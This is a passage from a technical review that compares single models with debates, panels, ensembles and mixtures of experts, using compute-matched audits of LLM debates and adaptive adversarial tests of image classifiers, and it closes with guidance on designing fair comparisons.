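Five samples can still be too weak a comparator for a debate among five models, because the debaters also read one another's messages and write new answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many samples use as many tokens as a debate among K models over T rounds:

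samples = KT + (T − 1) K (K − 1) r

The first term counts the answers the debaters write. The second counts the answers they read, since each model reads K − 1 answers in every round after the first. The factor r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample, and the prompt makes up the rest. For five models, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt, r is 0.5 and the debate uses as much compute as 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 samples.

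A debate and its comparator don't always have to use exactly the same resources. An experimenter can credit the debate with a gain only if it beats a comparator that used at least as many resources, but can rule out a gain if a comparator did as well using no more resources than the debate.

### The PACE audit

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this rule to 516 panel configurations from nine published studies. One of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows how the choice of comparison can reverse a result. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single run scored 0.670 and a debate among five copies scored 0.715, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a plain vote among the five answers that the debaters gave before reading one another's scored 0.747. The debate therefore used more computation than the vote and scored about three points lower.

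A debate can lower accuracy even if the models are more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one, because models that start out accurate have more right answers to lose than wrong answers to correct. Suppose 70% of the debaters are right. In each round, a wrong debater has a 20% chance of switching to the right answer, and a right one has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong answer. The first round corrects 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the answers and spoils 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%, so accuracy falls by one percentage point.

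The audit could compare the panel with both a single pass and repeated sampling in 318 configurations. The panel beat the single pass in 123 of these, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat repeated sampling. Many of those 53 gains over the single pass may have been due to chance, since only 15 were clearly larger than chance would produce.

Across all 474 comparisons with a sampled or resource-matched comparator, the panels scored 4.2 points lower on average (−0.042). They scored 5.1 points lower than sampled comparators and 1.2 points lower than comparators explicitly matched on a resource, though only two studies did this matching. Allowing for chance, the panel was clearly ahead in 35 comparisons and clearly behind in 171.

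These averages come from a selected set of studies. Six of the nine were sceptical audits, one paper supplied 180 of the 516 configurations, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five studies without a systematic search. For a new study in which the comparator scores 50%, the statistical model predicts that a panel could plausibly do anywhere from 13 points worse to 3 points better.

Some of the audited results favoured panels. Wunderlich and colleagues found an average gain of 2.0 points with roughly comparable computation. Ke and colleagues reported a gain of 8.9 points for their own method, though it trailed by 2.4 points in a later audit. In another comparison, a panel scored 96.5% against 57.0%, but the two sides did not have the same tools.

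Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Five copies of the model that debated for three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 samples scored 58.1% and used 13,982 tokens per question. Given the uncertainty in these results, debate could still have an advantage of up to 3.5 points. A mixture-of-agents was clearly worse, scoring 7.2 points below repeated sampling with the same number of tokens.

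The debaters all settled on the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, while five independent samples did so on only 2.4%. A user who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled more often by the debate. The content of the messages also seems to have mattered little, since accuracy fell by only 1.7 points when the debaters received messages about unrelated questions.

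### One reasoning budget, whole or divided

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, often called thinking tokens, before they answer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one model given a fixed budget of these tokens with a panel whose members split the same budget. It tests four models on two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

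The comparison covered five kinds of panel. In the first, the sequential panel, a planner splits the question into steps and each worker passes its result to the next. In the second, members have different roles, such as fact extractor and sceptic. In the third, two models debate, and in the fourth, a judge picks the best of several independent answers. The fifth solves subtasks in parallel. The table shows average accuracy for the first four and omits the fifth, which never had the highest average.

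| Thinking tokens allowed | Single model | Sequential | Roles | Debate | Judge picks an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Most of the panels beat the single model at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At 500 tokens and above, the single model had the best average score, but its lead over debate shrank from 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.6 at 10,000. With a large token budget, most of the panels did about as well as one model.

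Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue is also an exception to the averages. Debate beat the single model there by 3 to 5 points at every budget of 500 tokens or more, partly because the single model thought too little. When Tran and Kiela told it to analyse the question before answering, debate led by at most 3 points.

The budget was a cap, and the single models often used less of it than the panels did. With 1,000 tokens allowed on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash typically wrote 220 to 290 tokens of visible reasoning as a single model and 480 to 570 in the sequential panel. The panel still scored lower, at 28.7% against 33.1% for the single model.

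Tran and Kiela explain the result with the data processing inequality from information theory:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here Y is the right answer, C is everything the single model can read, M is the set of messages that panel members derive from C, and I measures how much information one quantity contains about another. The messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the text they came from, so a panel could not outperform a single model that used the whole text perfectly. Real models use text imperfectly, so a panel might help when the text is hard to use.

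### Damaged text, typos and reworded questions

To test that prediction, Tran and Kiela damaged the text that accompanied the MuSiQue questions and compared a single model with the sequential panel, giving each a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens. When they replaced 30% of the text with random tokens, the single model did better. At 50% the two were close, and at 70% the panel was clearly ahead. Masking the tokens produced a similar crossover. But the single model kept a small lead when they deleted 70% of the text, and it stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences.

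This result is the most direct evidence that a panel can be more robust than a single model using the same amount of computing. It comes from one model, Qwen3-30B, on one benchmark, and the panel had an advantage only when the damage was severe. The panel's members were copies of that model, so the result supports dividing the work into steps, not combining specialists.

The panel had no advantage on reworded questions. After automatic word substitutions, such as "established" for "founded", Qwen3-30B's score fell from 26.0% to 24.9% alone and from 22.9% to 20.4% in the sequential panel.

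In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025) added stray punctuation or spelling mistakes to maths questions and took votes of up to 25 answers from the same model. Averaged over six models and all conditions, including clean questions, accuracy rose from 65.8% with one answer to 77.4% with 25, and most of the gain came from the first five. With light punctuation noise, five answers brought most models close to their accuracy on clean questions. But real spelling mistakes, taken from Wikipedia's edit history, lowered accuracy by about 8% however many answers were in the vote.

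Sampling several times therefore gives a user more right answers to clean questions as well as misspelled ones. This resembles the result for deep ensembles on shifted images, although Alavi and colleagues did not measure effective robustness.

*EH-Benchmark Ophthalmic Hallucination Benchmark and Agent-Driven Top-Down Traceable Reasoning Workflow* (2025) tested a multi-agent system for eye medicine by shuffling the answer options and replacing words in the wrong ones with synonyms. The system's consistency, the share of questions it answered correctly in both runs, dropped by only 0.54%, a better result than any of the baselines, which were single Qwen models. This comparison cannot show how much of the benefit came from using several agents and how much from extra computation.

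### Drafts from the best model or from a mixed group

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the usual argument for a mixture-of-agents, that different models contribute different strengths. It replaced the drafts from six models with six drafts from the best of them, a method called Self-MoA, and used the same aggregator to merge each set. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with reference answers, answers merged from the mixed drafts won 59.1% of the time, and those merged from the best model's drafts won 65.7%.

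They then used three specialists: one for code, one for mathematics, and a general instruction model that did best on MMLU's exam questions. This is one of the few direct tests of specialist language models. The general model merged the drafts in every panel below.

| Method | MMLU (exams) | CRUX (code) | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, one answer | 66.2% | 36.3% | 53.8% | 52.1% |
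| Coding model, one answer | 60.9% | 49.5% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| Maths model, one answer | 54.4% | 27.9% | 69.6% | 50.6% |
| Three maths drafts and three coding drafts | 65.8% | 47.0% | 67.3% | 60.0% |
| Six drafts from the best model for each task | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% | 62.7% |

The mixed panel in the table had the highest average of the 13 mixtures tested. It beat the best single specialist by 5.3 points. But six drafts from one specialist, the coding model, averaged 59.7% when merged in the same way, so mixing specialists added only about 0.3 points. The coding model's result still involved two models, because the general model merged its drafts.

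The last row assumes someone knows which task each question belongs to. With that knowledge, a router could take one answer from the right specialist and average 61.7%, which is better than any mixed panel and needs one call instead of seven. As in the routing experiments, most of the value of specialists comes from knowing the type of task.

Repeated drafts did well because the quality of the drafts mattered more than their diversity. Li and colleagues fitted a linear model to about 70 panels per benchmark:

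panel accuracy = α × quality + β × diversity + γ

Quality is the average accuracy of the models that write the drafts, and diversity is the effective number of distinct drafts. Both are measured in standard deviations, so their coefficients, α for quality and β for diversity, can be compared. On the coding benchmark, α was 4.5 and β was 1.4. Raising diversity by one standard deviation therefore added 1.4 points, but if the change also lowered quality by one standard deviation, that drop took away 4.5 points. The coefficients were closer on MMLU, at 2.6 for quality and 1.8 for diversity.

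A mixed panel should do best when its members are about equally good but make different mistakes. Li and colleagues found some support for this on MMLU. They merged 30 answers from one model, then added a second model. Accuracy rose by about 2% when the second model was of similar quality, but fell by more than 1.5% when it was five points weaker. However, with the two equally good models, six drafts from one of them scored 71.3%, while an even mix scored 70.7%.

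Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, compared votes among three models with votes among one model's answers to three rewordings of a yes-or-no question. Votes among models mostly scored between their best and worst members. Votes among rewordings came closer to the best individual rewording or beat it, by 11.1 points on average for Llama models. That figure overstates the benefit, because the rewordings themselves often lowered scores. On one benchmark, GPT-4 scored 80.4% on the original questions, 77.9% with a vote over rewordings and 77.3% in a vote with two other models.

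### How often models make the same mistake

Voting among different models helps only to a limited extent because the models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often each pair of models on two public leaderboards chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
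|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

The result of a vote can depend on whether the models that are wrong choose the same answer. Suppose two of five models are right. The right answer wins with two votes if the other three each choose a different wrong option, but loses three to two if they all choose the same one.

Models from the same company agreed more often on the HuggingFace leaderboard. Choosing models from different companies doesn't solve the problem of shared mistakes, though, because more accurate models, which are the best candidates for a panel, also agree more. On Helm, the regression by Kim and colleagues predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate.

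Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, since two accurate models that give the right answer would both be marked wrong. Both leaderboards use questions from the MMLU family, and Li and colleagues used a corrected version of MMLU because the original contains such errors.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with newer models. It tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. A vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

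The vote beat the average member (about 0.746) by almost ten points but was six points worse than the best one, while using 15 times as many calls. Shared errors explain only part of the gap to the best model, since the vote also gave the weakest model, which scored 0.577, the same weight as the strongest. Luck inflates the 98.4% figure, as it does the oracle scores for routers.

Votes came closer to the best model on two other professional benchmarks. On a medical test, *From Small to Large* (2026) reports 88.0% for a vote of 12 models and 88.3% for the best one, and the vote cost 10.2 times as much. The best committee, chosen with hindsight, reached only 89.4% at 3.1 times the cost. On bioengineering questions, *BioEVAL* (2026) reports 90.0% for both the best model and a vote of the top three, and 91.1% for votes of the top five or seven.

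### Where panels have the best chance

If all members of a panel see the same question and no other evidence, discussion can help them use that information but cannot add to it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies three situations in which a panel could have a real advantage: the members hold different evidence, an outside check filters their changes, or their errors differ.

The case for panels is strongest when the evidence is divided among the models, because repeatedly sampling one model cannot supply a fact missing from its input. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with 200 artificial puzzles in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B chose among four candidates. All five copies received four clues that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also received two of six further clues that favoured the right one.

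Debate scored 18.2%, against 7.7% for a vote of the five members. A later vote with 30 calls used nearly as many tokens as the debate and scored 1.0%. Communication therefore did much better than voting, but both scored below the 25% expected from guessing. A debate with messages about unrelated puzzles did better than the real debate, at 24.8%, though it used 48% more tokens. One copy that saw all the clues scored 92.5% in a single call. The members disclosed all their private clues in only 6% of the puzzles, so they mostly failed to use the advantage the panel gave them. A stronger model might do better. The result suggests that evidence should be divided among members only when there is a reason, such as the privacy of patient records.

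An outside check, such as running a program to see whether it works, can stop a debate from replacing right answers with wrong ones. In the earlier example, a round of debate corrected 6% of the answers and made 7% wrong. A check that accepts 90% of the corrections and 20% of the harmful changes would reduce these figures to 5.4% and 1.4%, turning a loss of one point into a gain of four. In an exploratory test on 80 programming problems with divided evidence, a debate with such a check scored 8.7 points higher than one with irrelevant messages, but the 95% interval ran from −1.3 to 18.8 points. For a fair comparison, a single model needs the same check, because it could also write several programs and keep one that passes.

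Mixing different models to make their errors less correlated has had uneven results. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation between the members' errors fell by 0.175, but the vote improved by only 0.3 points.

Debate between two different models did better on questions about cultural norms. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) reports that the debaters beat their own single-model accuracy in 19 of 21 settings, but beat a model that reflects on its own answer in only 9. The final answers beat self-reflection in 20 settings, but a third model that scored 79.2% on its own judged those debates, so part of the gain may come from the judge.

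Choosing members specifically for different errors looks more promising. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended prompts. Two texts with shared patterns compress better together than apart:

distance = (size of both together − smaller size) / larger size

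If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, the distance between them is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. If they compress to 850 bytes together, the distance is 0.9. After adjusting for length and character frequency, Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models with a greater distance between their answers were somewhat less likely to share wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, even with accuracy and similarity of meaning held fixed.

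They then used the measure to choose panels of five models. Under a majority vote, these panels gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other panels of equally accurate models, but only slightly more right ones. A panel gives no answer unless at least three members agree, so much of the benefit came from withholding wrong answers. That could be useful on unfamiliar questions, where a user may prefer no answer to a wrong one. However, they compared the panels only with other panels, not with one model asked five times.

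## Ensembles and mixtures of experts under deliberate attack

A foggy photo may fool all three animal networks by chance, but an attacker looks for a change that will fool them all. A combination whose members make different mistakes is protected only if no single change can trigger enough of those mistakes at once. Several ensembles that did well in standard attack tests failed when testers adapted the attack to how each ensemble worked.

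### Searching for the worst input

Attack tests limit how much an image may change. A common limit for small photos lets each colour value move by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see. If δ is the change and y is the right answer, the attacker tries to

maximise L(Σ gᵢ(x + δ) fᵢ(x + δ), y), where no entry of δ is larger than 8/255

The gate and the experts both receive the altered image, so one change can send the image to the wrong expert and also fool that expert. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the model still gets right after the search.

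A random sample of foggy photos gives a fair estimate of accuracy in fog, but a search for the worst change gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better search may find failures it missed.

Independent errors also help less against deliberate attack than on natural photos. Suppose three networks each err independently on 20% of natural photos. All three will err on only 0.8% of them. But that figure doesn't predict how often an attack will succeed, because the attacker can search for the rare change to a photo that makes all three err.

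### Defences that failed an adapted test

Experimenters run the same standard search against every defence in a fixed test, but design the search around the defence in an adapted test. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues ran adapted tests on three combined defences, using about 100 images from each dataset.

One defence was Abbasi and Gagné's ensemble of specialists for recognising handwritten digits. It has a generalist for all ten digits and specialists that are each trained on a subset, such as the digits that attacked networks most often confuse with a 3. If an attack fools one member, the others should disagree, and the system treats disagreement as a warning. In Abbasi and Gagné's own fixed tests, the ensemble became less confident on altered images.

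He et al. then attacked all the members together. For every image they tried, they found a change that made the generalist and every relevant specialist agree on the same wrong digit. These changes were on average 81% larger than those that fooled a single network, so the ensemble made the attack harder, but the changes were still small.

Another defence, feature squeezing, compares a classifier's outputs on an image and on two simplified copies. Its designers reported that it distinguished altered images from ordinary ones with 99.74% accuracy. In the adapted test, He and colleagues evaded it on every image.

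The last defence combined three separately designed detectors and raised an alarm if any of them did. Evading all three required changing an image 60% more than fooling an undefended network did. Images built to evade one detector also evaded another in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair.

Seven years later, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that makes an ensemble out of one network. It takes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, reads predictions from several of the network's layers, and combines them with a rule meant to be more robust than an average. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on 100 images from each of two datasets.

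| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Fixed test | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Adapted test | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These are corrected figures. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, pointed out that the first version of the retest allowed changes up to 20 times larger than the limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error and repeated the retest, using a separate program to check the altered images. The defence kept some robustness within the proper limit, as Fort had argued, but far less than the fixed test suggested.

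Philippon and Gagné (2023) report in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to attacks adapted to them. They report better results than ordinary ensembles for a design in which each member learns a different way of dividing up the classes.

### How a combination hides its weakness

Most searches follow the slope of the loss, changing the image in whatever direction raises the loss fastest. This works badly when the slope is erratic or flat, which can happen when models are combined. Random noise changes the slope from one run to the next. A gate that picks a single expert makes the output jump, and a rule that ranks the members' outputs may respond to only one of them at a time. The search then stalls, so the test gives a high robust accuracy even though harmful changes exist. Researchers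 call this gradient masking.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the original search for harmful image changes in *Ensemble everything everywhere* was reliable. They modified the classifier so that every image was certain to have a nearby version with a different answer, then ran the same search. The search found such a version only 60% of the time, so its earlier failure to find a harmful change was weak evidence that none existed.

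A mixture with no defence can look robust. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, trained four gated experts on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Under a standard search for image changes that cause errors, run against the whole mixture, the mixture still classified 52.5% of images correctly. Under AutoAttack, a stronger set of searches, it classified 14.3% correctly. When the standard search concentrated on the experts, accuracy fell to 3.1%. The altered images went through the complete mixture in every test, so the standard search against the whole mixture could have found the same ones but missed them.

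On another dataset, though, attacking the whole mixture was the stronger test. The mixture got 14.2% of answers right under AutoAttack, compared with 29.2% when the attack concentrated on the experts.

### Routing and sensitivity to small changes

There is also a theoretical case that gating can help. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, analyse a model's Lipschitz constant, the largest amount by which its output can change per unit of change in the input. A model with a small constant is hard to fool with small changes. For two experts with gate weights p and 1 − p, their bound on the mixture's constant is

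larger of the experts' constants + largest value of p(1 − p) × |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| × ‖s₁ − s₂‖

Here s₁ and s₂ are the lists of numbers that the gate uses to score the experts. The gate adds the second term, which is large where the experts have similar weights but very different outputs. Suppose ‖s₁ − s₂‖ is 2. If the weights are equal, outputs that differ by 4 add 2 to the bound, while outputs that differ by 0.1 add only 0.05. If one expert has a weight of 0.99, even a difference of 4 adds only about 0.08. A mixture of specialists therefore needs a gate that gives one expert nearly all the weight wherever their outputs differ widely.

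The mixture may benefit through the first term, because each expert may be less sensitive than a single model that handles every example. Suppose half the examples vary only in one feature and the other half only in another, and each feature needs a weight of 3. A single linear model needs both weights, so its constant is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24. Two linear experts need one weight each, so each has a constant of 3. With E such groups of examples, each expert's constant is smaller than the single model's by a factor of √E. The advantage shrinks as the groups overlap, and it can reverse. The proof also holds fixed which expert handles each example, so it doesn't cover attacks on the gate.

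Puigcerver and colleagues then attacked vision transformers trained on ImageNet. One was a mixture of experts, with layers in which two of 32 experts processed each image patch, and the others were dense. The mixture made fewer errors than the basic dense network over a wide range of attack strengths. This was also true after adversarial training (training on attacked images).

The two networks used only roughly the same amount of computation, although the paper describes it as equal. The mixture used 12.4 billion operations per image and the dense network 8.9 billion. A larger dense network roughly matched the mixture's results with 17.9 billion, but no dense network was tested at 12.4 billion. The mixture also had a lower error on unaltered images, 17.8% against 19.3%, which may explain part of its lead under attack.

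Matching total parameters would instead test whether a dense network with as many weights as all the experts together is even more robust than the mixture. The dense network would need far more operations because it would use every weight on every patch. Puigcerver and colleagues build on a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke in which the lowest possible Lipschitz constant falls as the number of parameters grows, regardless of how many the model uses at a time. By that theorem, a mixture and a dense network of the same total size have the same lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, so the mixture's advantage would be that it needs fewer operations.

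The attacks often changed which experts the gate picked. In one layer, the change reached about 0.2 under the standard search and 0.5 under a stronger one, where 1 means a completely different choice. The mixture still kept its lead, and Puigcerver and colleagues infer that experts on either side of a gate's boundary give similar outputs. If so, the mixture was robust partly because its experts were interchangeable, contrary to the usual argument for specialists.

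### Training the gate and experts against attacks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, come close to matching the total parameters of a mixture and a full-size dense network. Each layer of their mixture has two experts, and each expert uses half the channels of the corresponding layer in the dense network. They also trained a small dense network the size of one path through the mixture. All the networks in the table had adversarial training. In the last column, training alternated between the gate and the experts so that each could adjust to the other.

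| Network and data | Small dense | Full dense | Mixture, ordinary method | Mixture, alternating method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.1% | 50.1% | 45.6% | 51.8% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 50.7% | 51.8% | 46.7% | 55.7% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 38.1% | 44.5% | 35.2% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 41.2% | 44.6% | 35.6% | 43.3% |
| Wide ResNet, ImageNet | 41.7% | 45.1% | 37.4% | 46.8% |

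With the ordinary method, the mixture was less robust than even the small dense network in all 12 combinations of network and dataset that Chen and colleagues tried. With the alternating method, it beat the full dense network in nine of the 12 while using less than half the operations. But these scores come from a standard search. In the four combinations they also tested with AutoAttack, the mixture's average lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.4 over the full network, and from 3.2 to 1.8 over the small one. So the mixture is clearly more robust than a dense network that uses a similar number of operations, but barely more robust than one of similar total size.

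Further experiments suggest that the gate is one weak point. Adversarially training only the gate raised an undefended mixture's robust accuracy from 0% to 37.6%. But a stable gate wasn't enough. The attacks left the gate's choices unchanged on 76% of images, and the mixture still misclassified more than half of those. When Chen and colleagues then trained the experts, overall robustness rose but the gate became easier to mislead.

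The gate can also make a mixture less robust than some of its experts are alone. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of standard image networks with expert layers and trained them on CIFAR-100. The layers improved robustness with adversarial training but helped little with normal training. The researchers then switched off the gate and sent every image to the same expert. In networks with 4 and 16 experts, some of these fixed experts reached a robust accuracy of about 25%, up to 7.5 points above the original network and higher than the complete mixture.

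A single expert path was more robust than the gated combination in a mixture trained with a balancing penalty. The penalty had failed to spread the training images evenly, so most went to a few experts. Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues suggest that this concentrated training made those experts robust. Choosing the best experts by their test scores exaggerates the gain somewhat. But since the single path was more robust than the combination, the benefit came from how the mixture trained that path rather than from combining experts at test time.

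Results on video suggest that standard tests may still miss weaknesses in gated models. In *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a mixture of four action-recognition networks with ordinary adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was 22% in a standard test, but only 5% in a test that targeted the gate and the experts together. With training designed to address this weakness, the mixture scored 34% in the joint test.

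The retrained mixture also beat a dense network in the standard test, 36.4% to 24.8%, with less than half the operations. But the dense network had only ordinary adversarial training. A mixture trained that way scored 19.2% in the same set of comparisons, so the lead comes from the new training method. Wang and colleagues did not report results for a dense network with similarly strengthened training.

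Specialists for different attacks have also beaten a single adversarially trained network, but in a less convincing test. In *Divided We Fall*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) combined nine CIFAR-10 networks, one trained on clean images and four on each of two kinds of attack. They then trained all nine together with a gate that assigns a weight to every network. The combination scored about 64% under a 100-step search, compared with 58% for one adversarially trained network, but needed roughly nine times as much computation to run.

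In the same test, an undefended network scored 37%, although Chen and colleagues' undefended mixture scored zero at the same limit. The results for one of the adversarially trained networks are another warning sign. It got 41.5% of answers right under a one-step search with a limit of 0.03, but 58% under the longer searches, which had a limit of 8/255 (about 0.031). If both limits use the same scale, the longer searches could have made every change that the one-step search made, so they missed many successful attacks. Meymani and Razavi-Far argue that they avoided gradient masking by attacking the complete system, but that alone doesn't ensure a search is strong enough.

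### Certified robustness

A mathematical guarantee avoids the problem of weak searches. Randomized smoothing, a method from Cohen and colleagues, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability p above one half, no change shorter than R can alter it:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.25, an answer that wins on 84.1% of noisy copies has a certified radius of 0.25, and one that wins on 97.7% has a radius of 0.50. Because p is estimated by sampling, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. The radius measures the length of the whole change, whereas the 8/255 limit applies to each colour value separately.

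Averaging suits randomized smoothing because it makes the answer steadier under noise. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, study the margin by which the winning class outscores another class. When they average similar networks, the variance of this margin falls by the same formula as that of averaged errors, with r as the correlation between networks. Suppose there are only two classes, and one network's margin under noise is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Its certified radius is then 0.25. Averaging four such networks with r = 0.2 reduces the variance to 40% of its original value, which raises the radius to about 0.40. But if the mean margin favours the wrong class, averaging makes the wrong answer steadier too.

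In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ensembles of 3 to 10 networks had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than that of their strongest member. This is good evidence for averaging, because the comparison is with the best member and no stronger attack can overturn the result. It doesn't show whether one larger network would do as well. Certification also takes a lot of computation, since it runs every network on thousands of noisy copies of each input, although Horváth and colleagues found ways to reduce the number of copies by a factor of up to 55 when the required radius is known in advance.

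Their analysis covers networks that differ only in their random seeds, so the gain does not depend on specialists. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) reports that certified robustness also improves when the ensemble's members are trained with different methods. Those members still perform the same task, and neither experiment tests whether specialists for different kinds of input would improve certified robustness further.

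## How to design a fair test of the claim

Most experiments on combined models leave out a comparison that could explain the gain. The table shows one prominent experiment, or group of experiments, for each of eight kinds of combination.

| Combination | Comparator | Missing comparator | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one image network (Abe and colleagues) | Many single networks, including a much wider one | A single network matched to the ensemble in total weights | Higher in-distribution accuracy, which the trend line takes into account |
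| A noise-and-blur specialist and a contrast specialist (Saikia and colleagues) | Two generalists | Two generalists with the smoothness penalty and all the augmentations | Extra training ingredients |
| A standard and a robust network (Kumar and colleagues) | Each member, and pairs of the same kind | One larger network | The robust member's own advantage |
| Experts inside a vision transformer (Li and colleagues) | A dense transformer with similar operations | A dense transformer with as many total parameters | 56% more parameters |
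| Gated language models from separate datasets (Cortes and colleagues) | One model retrained on all the data | Several generalists trained on all the data | Scarce data, which favours any ensemble |
| A router over language models (Wei and colleagues) | The largest model | Each of the other models alone | A smaller model may be better at factual questions |
| Panels of language models (audit by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi) | Often one answer from one model | Repeated answers that use as many tokens as the panel | Extra computation |
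| A mixture of experts under attack (Puigcerver and colleagues) | Smaller and larger dense networks | A dense network with equal operations | More operations and higher accuracy on unaltered images |

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by settling six things before looking at any test scores.

### Step 1: State the claim

The experimenter has to state whether the combination should beat its average member, its best member, a single model with the same resources, or the trend line for single models. For the animal classifiers, a testable claim would be that the three combined specialists score at least one point higher on photos taken in snow than one larger network with the same training photos.

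The test uses a one-point threshold because a large enough test can detect a gain of a tenth of a point, and few users would run three networks for that. A threshold also lets the experimenter show that two models are about equally good. Finding no significant difference doesn't show this, since a small test will miss most differences. In an equivalence test, the experimenter sets a margin, say one point either way, and calls the models equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within it. A difference of 0.2 points with a 90% interval from −0.5 to 0.9 meets this standard, but the result is inconclusive if the interval runs from −1.6 to 2.0. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on an earlier method that fixes these margins in advance.

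Anyone claiming that a router is better also has to specify whether they mean more accurate or better value for money. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) uses a strict definition that avoids putting a price on accuracy. One router dominates another if it costs no more, succeeds at least as often, and is better on at least one of the two. By this definition, a router that saves money but loses accuracy does not dominate the best single model, however high its average utility.

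### Step 2: Fix the comparators

A test of combined specialists needs four comparators:

1. each member alone;
2. the best member, chosen on validation data;
3. an ensemble of the same number of generalists, trained with every ingredient the specialists had;
4. one larger model, trained on the pooled data of all the specialists.

Comparing the combined specialists with each member alone shows whether combining them helped at all. Comparing them with an ensemble of generalists shows whether specialisation helped, because both ensembles benefit from averaging. The choice of generalists can change the result a great deal, as it did when Saikia and colleagues trained their pair of generalists with the specialists' extra augmentations.

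"Every ingredient" includes the training images, pretraining, augmentations, penalties, training time, calibration and the rule for merging outputs. Torti and colleagues controlled one such ingredient when they compared their routers with SharedTrunkNet, a more elaborate router. All the routers used the same frozen language model to read prompts, so a better prompt reader could not explain a difference in scores.

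The larger model needs its own tuning, since settings that suit the smaller member models may hold it back and make it a weak baseline.

### Why the best member in hindsight is unfair

Comparing a combination with whichever member scored highest on the test is unfair to the combination, because the highest score is partly luck. Suppose five members would each classify 75% of shifted photos correctly in the long run, and the test has 500 photos. Each member's score then has a standard error of 1.9 points. If the members err independently, the highest of the five scores will average about 77.3%. A combination with a true accuracy of 76.5% would score below that on average, even though it is better than every member. The bias is smaller when members fail on the same photos, because their scores are then more similar. With a correlation of 0.5 between members' errors, the highest score would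 average about 76.6%.

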